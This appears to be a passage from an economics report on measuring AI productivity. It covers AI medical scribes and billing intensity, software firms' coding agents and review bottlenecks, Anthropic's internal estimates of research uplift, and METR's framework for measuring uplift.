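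*A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026) reports a smaller trial, with 66 clinicians at the University of Wisconsin's health system. The researchers randomly assigned them to start using the scribe in week 1, 7 or 13, so the late starters served as controls. *Grand Rounds January 30, 2026* (Rethinking Clinical Trials, 2026) reports that burnout fell by 20 percent, with 21 fewer minutes a day spent on notes and 30 fewer minutes of work outside hours. When the researchers removed extreme values, the saving on notes remained, but the saving outside hours shrank to about 11 minutes and was no longer statistically significant.

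Burnout scores come from questionnaires, and doctors in both trials knew whether they had a scribe. Some of the improvement may therefore reflect enthusiasm for the technology. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, a review of the research, found that the plausible range of time savings includes zero.

Wisconsin also recorded a saving that does not depend on questionnaire answers. The number of its clinicians with a remote human scribe fell from 250 to 35, and the cost of that service fell by $4.4 million. If the notes are as good, this is a real productivity gain, because the hospital gets the same work done for less. Twenty patients said in interviews that their doctors had been more attentive and had explained things more clearly, but 856 were invited, and those who came forward may have been the most satisfied.

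### What scribes do to bills

*Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* (Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, April 2026) compared changes among 1,809 clinicians at five academic medical centres who received a scribe with changes among 6,772 who did not. For every eight hours of scheduled appointments, scribe users spent 16 fewer minutes on notes but only 13 fewer on the record system as a whole, so some of the time saved on notes went to other tasks in the system. They saw about half a visit more a week, a rise of 1.7 percent. Revenue from visits, valued at Medicare rates, rose by $167 a month per clinician.

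Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues (2026), in *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity*, examined billing more closely at one of those centres, the University of California, San Francisco. They analysed 1.2 million visits to 1,565 doctors, 698 of whom adopted a scribe, and adjusted for how ill the patients were and how long the visits lasted. Adopters billed 1.81 more relative value units a week, worth $3,044 a year at Medicare rates. They had 0.8 more visits a week and billed 0.04 more units per visit. Insurers did not refuse their claims more often.

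At 20 visits a week, about the average at the five centres, an extra 0.04 units a visit adds 0.8 units a week. By this rough estimate, higher billing per visit would account for a little under half of the gain and extra visits for the rest. The extra visits are real output, since more patients saw a doctor. The higher billing per visit is worth about $1,350 a year per doctor, and the study cannot show whether it reflects more care, better records or inflated codes.

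Doctors at these centres chose whether to use a scribe, and those who did may have been keener to bill fully or see more patients anyway. Before they adopted scribes, their billing had followed the same trend as other doctors' billing, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

Health systems and software companies report much bigger gains. *AI scribes, billing tools drive up healthcare costs* (Bruce, 2026) reports that one system earned $1,004 more a month per clinician, which is about six times the figure from the five centres. Dai and colleagues cite an 11 percent rise in billed work at Riverside Health in Virginia, a figure published by the scribe company Abridge. Healthcare Brew's *The benefits and hidden costs of AI scribes* adds that scribes had not led to more patient visits there. If both reports are right, almost the whole 11 percent came from billing each visit as more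 work, which closely resembles the clinic with 20 reclassified visits. However, Abridge sells scribes, so it has an incentive to publish its best results.

Trilliant Health followed six large health systems that had announced AI scribes. From 2018 to 2024, the share of established patients' visits billed at level 4 or 5 rose by between 7 and 12 percentage points in each system. For new patients, the share at one system rose from 60.5 to 80.0 percent. Trilliant suggests that neighbouring codes might differ by $10 to $40. Even at $40, billing 7 to 12 more visits in every hundred one level higher would add $2.80 to $4.80 to the average payment over the six years. That is 3 to 5 percent of a $100 visit, so the change would raise measured output per visit by less than 1 percent a year.

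It is unclear how much of that rise came from scribes. The study has no comparison group, the systems used scribes mostly late in the period, and the 2021 rule change fell in the middle of it. Level 4 visits were also becoming more common in doctors' offices generally. The University of Minnesota School of Public Health has begun a nationwide study of scribes covering visits, coding and total spending together.

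### Under-billed before, or over-billed now

Doctors and hospitals mostly argue that their old bills were too low because busy doctors leave out long-standing conditions and understate how hard a decision was. Trilliant Health adds that some doctors bill low because they fear prosecution for false claims. The Wisconsin researchers provide some support for the argument that old bills were too low. They scored how well each of 6,110 sampled notes matched the diagnoses on the final bill. Notes written with the scribe averaged 6.87 out of 10, against 5.94 for those that clinicians wrote themselves. A better match means that the note backs up the bill, but even a perfectly matching note can make a visit look more elaborate than it was.

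Insurers say that the same care now costs more. DHI, a digital health publication, gives the example of a visit billed at level 5 instead of level 3 although the doctor did nothing different. *Hospitals say they're losing the AI billing war* (Emerson, 2026) reports an estimate by the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, which represents a large group of American insurers, that more complex coding by hospitals had cost its members $942 million through 2025. About 70 percent came from secondary diagnoses, some of which software can pick out from a single laboratory result, according to Bot Mutiny's *BCBSA* (2026). The insurers found no matching change in treatment.

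An earlier Blue Cross analysis covered maternity patients diagnosed with anaemia from blood loss. TechTarget's *How AI scribes are shifting coding intensity reimbursement* reports that many of these women never had a transfusion or other appropriate treatment, and puts the extra spending at $22 million over 2023 and 2024. HFMA, an association for hospital finance staff, published a reply saying that doctors often treat anaemia after childbirth with iron or just monitor it, so the lack of a transfusion does not make the diagnosis wrong.

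Hospitals can be overpaid even when every diagnosis they record is accurate. Hospital payment rates generally reflect what it cost to treat patients with the same recorded diagnoses in earlier years. If hospitals used to record mainly the severe cases and now record the mild ones too, the average patient with a given recorded diagnosis costs less to treat than before, so the average payment is too high, at least until the payer resets the rates.

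The American Hospital Association's *Fact Sheet* (2026) calls the insurers' claims unsubstantiated and says they ignore other causes of higher coding, such as an ageing population. But ageing is gradual and would not explain a sharp rise over two or three years. The insurers' evidence is also incomplete, because a claim shows the codes and treatments but not which software suggested them. The sum of $942 million over three years, or about $314 million a year, is also small compared with the roughly $1.2 trillion that private insurers paid for American health care in 2019.

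Insurers and providers seem to disagree less in private. Caroline Pearson, who runs the Peterson Health Technology Institute, a non-profit research organisation, said that investors, insurers and providers at a closed meeting thought it "quite clear scribes are increasing coding intensity" (Trang, 2026, in STAT).

Who is right in this dispute matters less for output figures than for insurers. If the 20 patients in the example always received level 4 care that the clinic used to bill as level 3, the new output of $11,000 is correct and the old $10,000 was too low, but the recorded growth of 10 percent is still false because the care did not change. If they really received level 3 care in both periods, the new total is wrong too. Growth is real only if the care itself changed, for instance because a doctor saw a forgotten condition in the record and began to treat it. Dai and colleagues consider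 that possible, but none of these studies measured it.

### Insurers respond

Some insurers now reduce or review claims billed at the higher codes. According to Dai and colleagues, Cigna began in October 2025 to automatically cut many level 4 and 5 claims by one level unless the notes clearly support the higher level. Aetna Better Health, which runs plans for people on low incomes, has introduced similar reviews. Insurers can also audit more claims or lower their rates for everyone when contracts are renewed.

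A cut in rates also affects clinics that never bought the software. Suppose two clinics each earn $10,000 a month from the same insurer. The first installs a scribe and its bills rise to $11,000. To bring its total spending back to $20,000, the insurer cuts all its rates by 4.8 percent. The first clinic now earns $10,476 and the second $9,524, so the second has a strong reason to install a scribe too. Once it does, the insurer must cut rates by 9.1 percent from their original level, and both clinics earn $10,000 again, minus the cost of the software.

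The price index follows what providers receive, so it now records a 9.1 percent fall in the price of every code. Dividing $20,000 by an index of 90.9 gives real output of $22,000. The statistics would show 10 percent more care at lower prices, although the amount of care is unchanged and the clinics have an extra expense. The output figures would be wrong even though the insurer had brought spending back to its starting level.

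In practice the insurer would cut payments more slowly and less exactly, and early adopters could keep their gains for years. Medicare Advantage already works somewhat like the example, since the government reduces payments across the board to offset heavier coding. But unlike the insurer in the example, Medicare Advantage insurers earn more when more illness is recorded. Trilliant Health notes that Kaiser Permanente, which is both an insurer and a provider, agreed to pay $556 million to settle allegations of fraudulent coding.

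Hospitals and insurers are also buying software to argue with each other. Peterson Health Technology Institute's *Administrative AI Current Use and Potential Impact* (2026) draws on a January 2026 workshop with leaders from hospitals, insurers, technology companies and government. According to Fierce Healthcare's *AI speeds up prior auth, coding while driving higher costs*, participants described "bot wars", in which automated systems on each side send more and more requests and replies. The institute found no evidence that AI had lowered the average cost of a claim once the price of the software was included. LaPointe (2026) reports in *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree* that the billing companies blame the payment system rather than the tools. They have a point, since an AI scribe could not raise a bill if the payment did not depend on the note.

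The contest over billing codes probably does little for patients, who pay for it through premiums and, if they have high deductibles, directly. Axios' *How AI is making health care even less affordable* (2026) reports a forecast by the accounting firm PwC that employers' medical costs will rise 9 percent in 2027, with AI documentation among the largest causes. The forecast is the judgement of actuaries, not a measurement, and it looks high next to the few thousand dollars a year per doctor found in the controlled studies.

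AI scribes benefit doctors by reducing typing and exhaustion, regardless of how they affect billing codes. National output figures leave out this benefit because nobody pays for it separately.

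## Software firms that adopted coding agents

Software companies keep unusually detailed records, so economists can follow a piece of work from the first line of code to the finished product and see where the gain from AI shrinks.

A programmer saves work in small batches called commits. When a feature or repair is ready, the programmer submits it as a pull request, and a colleague reads the code and either approves it or asks for changes. Only approved code goes into the product. AI assistants suggest code as the programmer types or asks questions. AI agents take on a whole task, edit the files and submit the result with little help. According to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026), agents started 110 million pull requests in September on GitHub, a site where developers store and review code. That was over 40 percent of the total, up from 17 percent in March.

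### More code, few extra finished tasks

In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (2026), the Harvard economists Chen and Stratton used records from Jellyfish, which makes software that companies use to monitor their engineering teams. The August 2026 version covers about 300 million events, such as commits, completed tasks and calendar meetings, at 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026. They also knew when each firm had adopted coding assistants and agents.

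Because firms adopted the tools at different times, Chen and Stratton could compare adopters with firms that did not have them yet. If pull requests rose 33 percent at the adopters and 10 percent at the others, the estimated effect would be 23 percentage points. The comparison is valid only if both groups would have grown at the same rate without the tools. Chen and Stratton think they would have, because security checks, legal approval and trial projects take much longer at some firms than at others, probably for reasons unrelated to growth.

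| Change after adoption | Assistants | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +12% (not significant) | +30% |
| Commits | +9% | +20% |
| Pull requests | +5% (not significant) | +23% |
| Finished tasks | small rise, not significant | small rise, not significant |

A task counts as finished when the team closes its entry in Jira, a work-tracking program, after the code is running in the product. Chen and Stratton also counted completed "epics" (whole projects or features) and again found only a small rise that could be due to chance.

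Agents may have had some effect on the number of finished tasks, but the estimates rule out a rise of more than 12 percent. At least three-fifths of the 30 percent increase in code therefore did not lead to a matching increase in finished work. The firms could have been finishing the same number of larger tasks, so Chen and Stratton used machine learning to predict how long an engineer would need for each task. They found no change in the average. Tasks could still contain more code. If an agent writes 130 lines where a person would have written 100, the line count rises but the customer gets the same feature.

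The study found no significant change in employment either. Its estimates rule out a fall after adoption of more than 2.9 percent in a firm's total workforce and 13.8 percent in its number of engineers. Because BEA often uses cost to value software that a firm develops for its own use, official statistics would barely show an increase in the number of tasks finished by the same staff.

### A process with one faster stage

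Chen and Stratton explain the gap with a model in which agents change both the number of drafts and their quality. Review can become the bottleneck if the same reviewers have more drafts to review, or if the drafts are worse and take longer to review.

The records fit this account. Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), an AI-written article about the study, reports that average review time rose 49 percent and comments per pull request rose 35 percent. The share of pull requests that reviewers sent back for changes rose from 13 to about 25 percent. Pull requests were no larger than before, so reviewers were probably not just reading more code each time.

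Suppose a team has 300 working hours a week, and each change to its product takes two hours to write and one to review, so it finishes 100 changes a week. Agents then make writing 30 percent faster, cutting writing time to 1.54 hours per change.

| | Hours spent writing | Hours spent reviewing | Changes drafted | Changes finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before agents | 200 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Faster writing, nobody changes jobs | 200 | 100 | 130 | 100 |
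| Faster writing, some writers move to review | 182 | 118 | 118 | 118 |
| Faster writing, review takes 49% longer, nobody changes jobs | 200 | 100 | 130 | 67 |
| Faster writing, review takes 49% longer, some writers move to review | 152 | 148 | 99 | 99 |

If everyone keeps doing the same work, the team drafts 130 changes a week and finishes 100, so 30 more drafts wait for review each week. If some writers start reviewing, the team finishes 118. The gain is 18 percent rather than 30 because reviewing, a third of the work, is no faster than before.

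If the agents' drafts also take 49 percent longer to review and nobody changes jobs, the team finishes only 67 changes a week, a third fewer than it did without agents. Moving people to review brings the number back to 99, almost exactly what the team finished at the start. Even if agents wrote code instantly and the whole team only reviewed, it would finish only 201 changes a week (300 ÷ 1.49).

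The split of two hours to one is an assumption, and part of the 49 percent may be time that pull requests spent waiting. But the example shows why the cause of the delay matters. A company can move people to review if there are simply more drafts, but if the drafts are worse, each reviewer also gets less done, and better agents would help more. Sassone's office model has a similar bottleneck, except that support work is the slow stage.

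### From lines of code to releases

A second study, *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), combines the public GitHub activity of more than 100,000 developers with Microsoft's internal records of which AI tools they used. It covers three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone until the task is done.

The economists matched each adopter with a developer who had been similarly active in the same calendar week one year earlier, rather than with one from the same period, because many developers who appeared not to use AI were probably using it privately. The table shows output after a developer adopted all three kinds of tool, as a multiple of what it would otherwise have been.

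| Stage | Output with all three tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Each generation of tools increased commits more than the last, by 40 percent with autocomplete alone, 140 percent with the first kind of agent, and 180 percent with both kinds of agent. Every generation increased releases much less than it increased the amount of code written. Autocomplete raised lines of code by 228 percent and releases by 10 percent. Agents working alongside the developer raised lines of code by 741 percent and releases by 20 percent.

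Demirer and his colleagues fitted these numbers to a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. They estimated an elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other, of 0.25. At zero, more of one input is useless without more of the other. Above one, a firm could do almost entirely without the scarcer input if it had enough of the other.

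If a stage gives equal weight to code and human effort (the paper's weights may differ), that estimate implies:

finished output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × human effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

Human effort and code both start at 1. If human effort stays at 1 and the amount of code doubles, finished output rises 21 percent. Output rises 26 percent if the amount of code grows tenfold or even without limit, so further gains depend on human effort.

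The economists also counted new apps in the Apple App Store, the Google Play Store, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge. The number of new apps had risen since mid-2025, sharply in the Apple and Chrome stores and hardly at all on SourceForge. But total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four, and a larger share of new apps failed to find even a modest audience. The additional apps may be poor, or people may need time to discover them, and the data do not show which.

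These effects on code are much larger than Chen and Stratton's, partly because Chen and Stratton measured whole firms, including engineers who rarely used the tools. The effects may also be larger because developers adopt a new tool when they already have a lot to build. Demirer and colleagues tried to allow for this by matching on earlier activity and by running the same test on coding tools without AI. In both studies, the gain is still smaller for finished work than for code written.

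CircleCI, which runs automatic tests on code, has similar records for 28 million test runs. According to the technology publisher O'Reilly, developers in these records were very active on separate working copies of their products, while the flow of changes into the main versions was flat or falling.

A 30 percent rise in releases is still a substantial gain if the releases are as good as before. Demirer and colleagues could judge quality only indirectly, from ratings and downloads, and their data exclude software that companies write for their own use. Some of the code may not have shipped yet (Quartz, 2026).

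### Waiting for a reviewer

A bottleneck can cause delay even when reviewers can keep up on average. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, apply a standard formula from the theory of queues to work that needs human attention:

average wait = (utilisation ÷ (1 − utilisation)) × ((1 + variability) ÷ 2) × average time per task

Utilisation is the share of reviewers' time that incoming work takes up. Variability is the square of the ratio of the standard deviation of task times to their mean, so it is zero when every task takes equally long.

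Suppose a review takes an hour on average, with variability of 1, and reviewers spend 70 percent of their time on reviews. A pull request then waits an average of 2.3 hours before anyone opens it. If agents increase pull requests by 23 percent, reviewers are busy 86 percent of the time and the wait rises to 6.2 hours. If reviewers were only 50 percent busy to begin with, the same increase lengthens the wait from 1 hour to 1.6. If they were 85 percent busy, more work arrives than they can do, and the queue grows without limit.

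Bartolucci and Vivo focus on another cause of delay, which can arise even if no extra work comes in. AI usually saves a little time on each task, but an error that a reviewer misses can take a long time to repair. Suppose a task takes an hour by hand, with a standard deviation of half an hour. With AI, a person spends half an hour checking a draft, but one draft in 20 contains an error that gets past the check and takes eight hours to repair. The average human time per task falls 10 percent, from 1 hour to 0.9 (0.5 + 0.05 × 8). The table uses their formula to compare the average wait.

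| Tasks arriving per 100 hours | Average wait, work done by hand | Average wait, with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.6 hours | 1.8 hours |
| 80 | 2.5 hours | 5.5 hours |
| 97 | 20.2 hours | 14.7 hours |

With AI, the team spends less time on the average task, but at 50 or 80 tasks people wait longer because an eight-hour repair delays everything behind it. Near full capacity, the small saving in average time matters more than the occasional long repair, so AI shortens the wait if the number of tasks stays the same. If faster drafting raises that number by 23 percent, from 80 to 98.4, the wait with AI rises from 5.5 to 16.6 hours. Faster drafting therefore helps an overloaded team only if checking and repairing take less human time than doing the work by hand, and if the team does not use up the saving on additional drafts.

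Reviewers also have a reason to check less as their queue grows. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, a longer queue means that each minute of checking delays more work, so a sensible reviewer lets more low-risk drafts through unread. In an example from *Execution and Evaluation* (Gan, 2026), automatic tests can check 20 percent of the work and reviewers have time for half of the rest, so 60 percent is checked in total. If the volume of work doubles and reviewers have no more time, the total falls to 40 percent.

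Both papers describe what would happen under certain assumptions, but neither tests those predictions on software firms. Chen and Stratton's records suggest that reviewers at those firms mostly spent longer on each pull request rather than approving more without careful review.

### The cost of supervising agents

Checking an agent's work is a new kind of overhead. In a newer version of their paper, dated 14 November, Chen and Stratton estimate how much labour moved into it. After firms adopted agents, labour spent on coding fell 22.7 percent and labour spent on review rose 43.4 percent, according to Woodruff's newsletter article *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (2026). If total hours on the two activities stayed the same, review grew from about a third of those hours to about half. The example of the 300-hour team, in which writing fell 24 percent and review rose 48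 percent, is roughly in line with these estimates.

Josh King, chief technology officer of the AI company &above, told LeadDev, a publication for software managers, that review is "now about half of a developer's job". One of the firm's projects used to have three or four pull requests open at once and now has more than 20.

Reviewers are often the most experienced and expensive people. Woodruff reports that in the November data, 82.8 percent of reviews came from someone who already knew that part of the code. One junior engineer told Chen and Stratton that only one senior engineer was allowed to approve changes to their project, and that this person could look at the junior's work about once a week. New employees cannot take over such reviews until they have learned the code.

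Suppose only senior engineers, at $100 an hour, can review changes, while writing them costs $60 an hour. Before agents, the example team spent $12,000 on writing and $10,000 on review, or $220 for each of its 100 changes. With agents, it spends about $9,100 on writing and $14,800 on review, or roughly $241 for each of 99 changes. The cost per change rises about 10 percent, not counting the price of the agents.

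People are also supervising more agents on longer tasks. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), most of them OpenAI employees or contractors, analysed the use of OpenAI's agent Codex. More than 10 percent of users manage three or more agents at once at some point each week. In the first half of 2026, the share of individual users who had given Codex at least one task that would take an experienced person over eight hours rose nearly tenfold. Handing over a day's work takes a few minutes, but someone has to read the result. The paper also reports that the median OpenAI researcher generated more than 50 times as much text with AI in June 2026 as in November 2025. That figure counts all the text generated, whether or not anyone read or used it.

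Lyu, Williams and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 people who build agents for software engineering and surveyed 80 more for *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?*. They found that as code became easier to produce, the bottleneck moved to other work. Reviewing generated code and testing how agents behave had become central parts of the job, and older work on requirements, coordination and deployment had become more noticeable. They also described "comprehension debt", which builds up when agents add code faster than developers can understand it. It causes problems later, when someone has to change code that nobody on the team has properly read.

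People who supervise coding agents are poor judges of how much time the work takes. In a METR trial reported by Quartz, developers thought AI had made them 20 percent faster, but they had taken 19 percent longer. METR later found some signs of a speedup with newer tools.

### Quality and later maintenance

If agents wrote much worse code, the extra finished tasks would be worth less than they seem, and firms would have to make more repairs later. The evidence so far is mostly reassuring about code that has passed review. Woodruff reports that bug reports per developer did not change significantly after firms adopted agents in Chen and Stratton's November data. However, Jira bug reports would miss some serious failures, and the paper has no data on outages.

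*Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) compares pull requests by five agents with human ones in popular GitHub projects. The agents' code had warning signs of security problems no more often than human code and needed no more follow-up work per line. The agents differed more from one another than they did, overall, from people. The odds that a project later undid a change were half as high for the best agent as for people, and 31 percent higher for the worst agent than for people. If projects undid 2 percent of human changes, they would undo about 1 percent of the best agent's and 2.6 percent of the worst agent's.

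The study offers two possible reasons for the good results. Agents may write cautious, conventional code, or people may give them small, clearly defined tasks. In the second case, the comparison would make the agents look better than they are, and the results might get worse as people delegate longer tasks.

These findings are compatible with a sharp rise in reviewers' requests for changes at Jellyfish's customers. Reviewers see every draft, while bug reports and changes that were later undone mostly involve code that reviewers had already corrected and approved. Final quality may be about the same as before because these companies now spend more on checking.

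Research on public projects raises more doubts about how carefully people review code. *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0 (2025)* reported that reviewers dealt with pull requests from OpenAI Codex about ten times faster than those from humans, which could mean that the requests were simple or that nobody read them closely. Awan (2026), in *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, studied 669 developers on 103 projects before and after agents arrived. Reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive, but the same happened on projects without agents, so Awan attributes the change to a wider trend. Developers who worked with agents also tested their code slightly more and wrote 77 percent longer pull request descriptions.

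Some of the extra work falls on people who never chose to use an agent. Scientific American describes engineers who spend time finishing their co-workers' incomplete AI-made programs, and core developers of open-source projects who have to sort through poor submissions. This work lowers their productivity, while the people who submitted the code appear to have produced more.

### Newer agents and faster review

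In Chen and Stratton's observational study, firms chose when to adopt agents, and some may have done so because they expected a busy year. All the firms were Jellyfish customers, and companies that pay to track their engineers may be better organised than most. Jellyfish supplied the data and checked the paper for confidential information, but did not review its findings.

Longer reviews may also reflect stricter rules rather than worse code. The junior engineer they interviewed said the company began requiring senior approval of AI-written code after such code caused outages. If rules like this explain most of the delay, companies could speed up review by relaxing them, at some risk of further outages. But Demirer and colleagues found the same shrinking gains among developers on public GitHub projects, which company approval rules are unlikely to explain.

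The August version's data have a serious limitation because they end in March 2026, before most agent-written pull requests reached GitHub. The November version extends the data to August 2026 and covers 655 firms. According to Woodruff, agents raised lines of code by 44 percent, pull requests by 35.7 percent and finished tasks by 13.7 percent. Chen and Stratton describe the effect on finished tasks as borderline. Firms probably did get more done, but finished tasks rose less than a third as much as lines of code. The time from submitting a pull request to approval rose 56.1 percent. Reviewers took 59.9 percent longer to begin, and the reviews themselves took 58.5 percent longer.

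According to Pipeline Mag, nearly 80 percent of the firms had AI review tools by March 2026, but the tools commented on only about 11 percent of pull requests and wrote 23 percent of all review comments. If AI tools could reliably do the whole job, the review queue would disappear. In the meantime, a company can expand its automated tests or have agents submit smaller changes. In Gan's example, doubling the volume of work does not harm a task that tests can check completely.

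Reorganisation may bring larger gains, as it did when factories gave each machine its own electric motor. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), based on interviews with people at 58 companies that use its models, reports that the most valuable uses often involved redesigning jobs and workplaces around AI. Anthropic sells the models, and its customers are not a random sample of companies.

The same interviews found few layoffs but less hiring. Gan argues that people learn to judge work by doing it themselves, so a company that hires fewer beginners now will have fewer experienced reviewers later. Gan has not been able to test this because the effect would take years to appear.

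According to Woodruff, Chen and Stratton also projected that software output would rise by 2031, by 58 percent if review continues at its present pace and by 341 percent if review speeds up as much as coding does. Woodruff worries that managers who see the second figure will be tempted to approve more code automatically, or to set targets for approval times that reviewers meet by reading less. Approval times would then fall as they would if review had improved, and a company might not notice the difference until its software failed.

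## Anthropic's eightfold rise in code, and speed versus value

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has reported a far larger rise in code than the 30 to 44 percent that Chen and Stratton estimated for Jellyfish's customers. Its typical engineer merged eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, according to *When AI builds itself*, which Anthropic published in June. Merging code means adding it to the company's shared codebase, so the figure excludes abandoned drafts.

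Lines of code per engineer were flat from 2021 to 2024. They began to climb in 2025, when Claude could run code as well as suggest it, and climbed faster in 2026, when the models could work alone for longer. Claude wrote a few percent of the code Anthropic merged before the company launched its agent Claude Code in February 2025, and more than 80 percent by May 2026. Anthropic gives the baseline for the eightfold rise as 2024 in one place and as 2021 to 2025 in another. If the second is right, the rise since 2024 was slightly more than eightfold, because growth in 2025 raised the baseline.

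Anthropic warns that lines of code measure quantity, not quality, and that the eightfold rise is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". Many of its staff, though not all, think Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and is about as good now. Human review has also become a bottleneck at Anthropic, as it has at other software firms.

In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff. The median respondent thought that Mythos Preview, Anthropic's best model at the time, let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI, on the kinds of project they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic believes the true figure was somewhat lower.

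### The pace of progress

Anthropic's researchers write code to build better models. The company's safety policy includes a threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research, for example by doubling the pace of progress. In the April 2026 system card for Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic said its staff reported an average productivity uplift of about fourfold, but it estimated that overall progress was less than twice as fast. It thought that doubling the pace through such gains would take an uplift roughly ten times larger.

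Both estimates can be right because research needs computing power as well as people. Researchers have to test promising ideas on large numbers of chips, and writing the test code faster does not give them more chips. Anthropic also assumes that each further improvement in its models takes more effort than the last.

Another of the company's measures, an index that combines the models' scores on hundreds of tests, is closer to its real output. Progress on this index sped up in the period before Mythos Preview by a factor of 1.86 to 4.3, depending on where Anthropic divided the earlier period from the later one. Anthropic interviewed the people involved and concluded that the gains it could identify came from human research, with little help from the weaker models of the time, so this speedup doesn't appear to be the doubling in question. It has given outside reviewers more detail about this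 than it has published.

Staff had also claimed early on that Mythos Preview had made several major research contributions by itself. Anthropic investigated and found that the contributions were real but smaller than people had thought. In some cases the model had reliably carried out a method that a person had specified.

Anthropic reported much the same in later system cards. In June, it wrote in the Mythos 5 card that AI's effect was "well short of a sustained, AI-attributable doubling" of the company's pace of progress, and that the gains were mainly in engineering, not research judgment. In July, it concluded that Claude Opus 5 did not cross the threshold either. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported in August that the company considered its research significantly faster because of AI, but not yet twice as fast.

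In the September card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic still saw no sustained doubling, but it was less confident than before. It saw early signs of acceleration, and its models now do too well on its most concrete research tests for those tests to be useful. It added that its indicators lag, so a very recent speedup might not show. Mythos 5 and 5.1 were both about as far above the old trend on the index as Mythos Preview, so the jump in spring looks like a single step up.

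The September card also describes AI as a key factor in "maintaining the current rate of progress", which is different from claiming that AI made progress faster. If improvements get harder to find every year, AI could contribute a great deal while the pace stays the same, and a comparison with earlier years would understate its value.

Anthropic has reasons both to overstate and to understate its productivity gains. It sells coding agents, so large gains help its sales, but a doubling of its pace would cross a threshold in its own safety policy.

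### Three measures of uplift

A fourfold gain in output can mean several things, because people change what they work on when AI makes some tasks cheaper. METR distinguishes the old tasks, which a person would do in a typical day without AI, from the new tasks, which the same person chooses when AI is available. It then defines three measures:

uplift on old tasks = time the old tasks take without AI ÷ time they take with AI

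uplift on new tasks = time the new tasks would take without AI ÷ time they take with AI

uplift in value = value of the day's work with AI ÷ value of the day's work without it

In METR's example, a software engineer works eight hours a day and splits the time equally between writing documents and writing pull requests. Each document or pull request takes an hour. AI halves the time for a pull request but doesn't speed up writing documents.

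| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Hours per document | 1 | 1 |
| Hours per pull request | 1 | ½ |
| Documents a day | 4 | 4 |
| Pull requests a day | 4 | 8 |

The old tasks, four documents and four pull requests, take eight hours without AI and six with it, so the uplift is 8 ÷ 6 ≈ 1.33, or 33 percent. The new tasks, four documents and eight pull requests, would take 12 hours without AI and take eight with it, so the uplift is 12 ÷ 8 = 1.5, or 50 percent.

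To calculate the uplift in value, METR needs to assume how much the engineer's employer gains from each mix of work. It uses this formula:

value = √(documents × pull requests)

The formula implies that each kind of work is worth more when there is more of the other. The day's value rises from √16, or 4, to √32, or about 5.66, a gain of 41 percent.

The uplift in value is at least 33 percent. The engineer could have used the time that AI saved to make 5⅓ documents and 5⅓ pull requests in eight hours, a third more of each, which would have raised the value of the day by exactly 33 percent. The engineer chose to make more pull requests instead, which was worth more.

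It also can't be higher than 50 percent. Without AI, the engineer could have produced the same four documents and eight pull requests in 12 hours, but would have done better to produce six of each, worth √36, or 6. A day with AI is therefore worth less than a 12-hour day without it, and the same as a day of about 11.3 hours.

The economist Konüs worked out the same relationship for prices in 1924. If the price of beef doubles, the rise in the cost of a shopper's old basket overstates the harm, because the shopper can buy more chicken instead. The rise in the cost of the new basket understates the harm, because it leaves out the loss from eating less beef. The true rise in the cost of living lies between the two. In METR's example, hours take the place of prices. The old tasks take 75 percent as long as before and the new ones 67 percent, while the time needed to produce a given amount of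 value falls to 71 percent.

In the earlier example of apples and oranges, BEA took the geometric mean of the two answers. Here, the geometric mean of 1.33 and 1.50 is 1.41, which exactly matches the uplift in value, but only because of the formula METR chose for value. With other formulas, the mean would usually be an approximation, and a poor one when AI speeds up some tasks enormously.

The gap between the measures also widens quickly. If a pull request takes five hours without AI and one hour with it, the same formula gives an uplift of 67 percent on old tasks, 124 percent in value and 200 percent on new tasks. A company could honestly report any of these, and the largest is three times the smallest.

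Cunningham and Whitfill (2026) prove in *Formal Uplift* that value lies between the other two measures under certain assumptions, including that doubling every kind of work doubles its value. According to Windfall Trust's *Brief #11*, the philosopher Toby Ord criticised these assumptions, and the economists replied that their main point holds under broader ones.

The proof also makes an assumption that is harder to defend, that people know how much AI speeds up each task and divide their time to produce the most value. METR notes that people may misjudge the speedup, may be spending time learning tools that will help them later, or may have little reason to maximise their productivity. If the effect is strong enough, the order can reverse. An engineer who moves to pull requests because they are fun, while the team waits for documents, might produce less value than before.

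### Cadillac tasks

METR calls a task a "Cadillac task" if a person does it only because AI has made it quick, and its value is much lower than the time saved suggests. The name comes from *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory* (Cunningham, 2026), which suggests that AI mostly works like a price change that makes a Cadillac cost the same as a Toyota, rather than one that lowers the price of every car. Someone who then buys a Cadillac is better off, but by less than the drop in its price, because they would never have paid the old price.

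Cunningham gives a more extreme example, in which someone invents a way to turn lead into gold and the price of gold falls by 99 percent. People who bought no gold before would save nothing on their old purchases. But if they now spend 1 percent of their income on gold objects, everything they buy would have cost about twice their income at the old prices. It would be absurd to say that their real income had doubled, since they had been content with steel objects.

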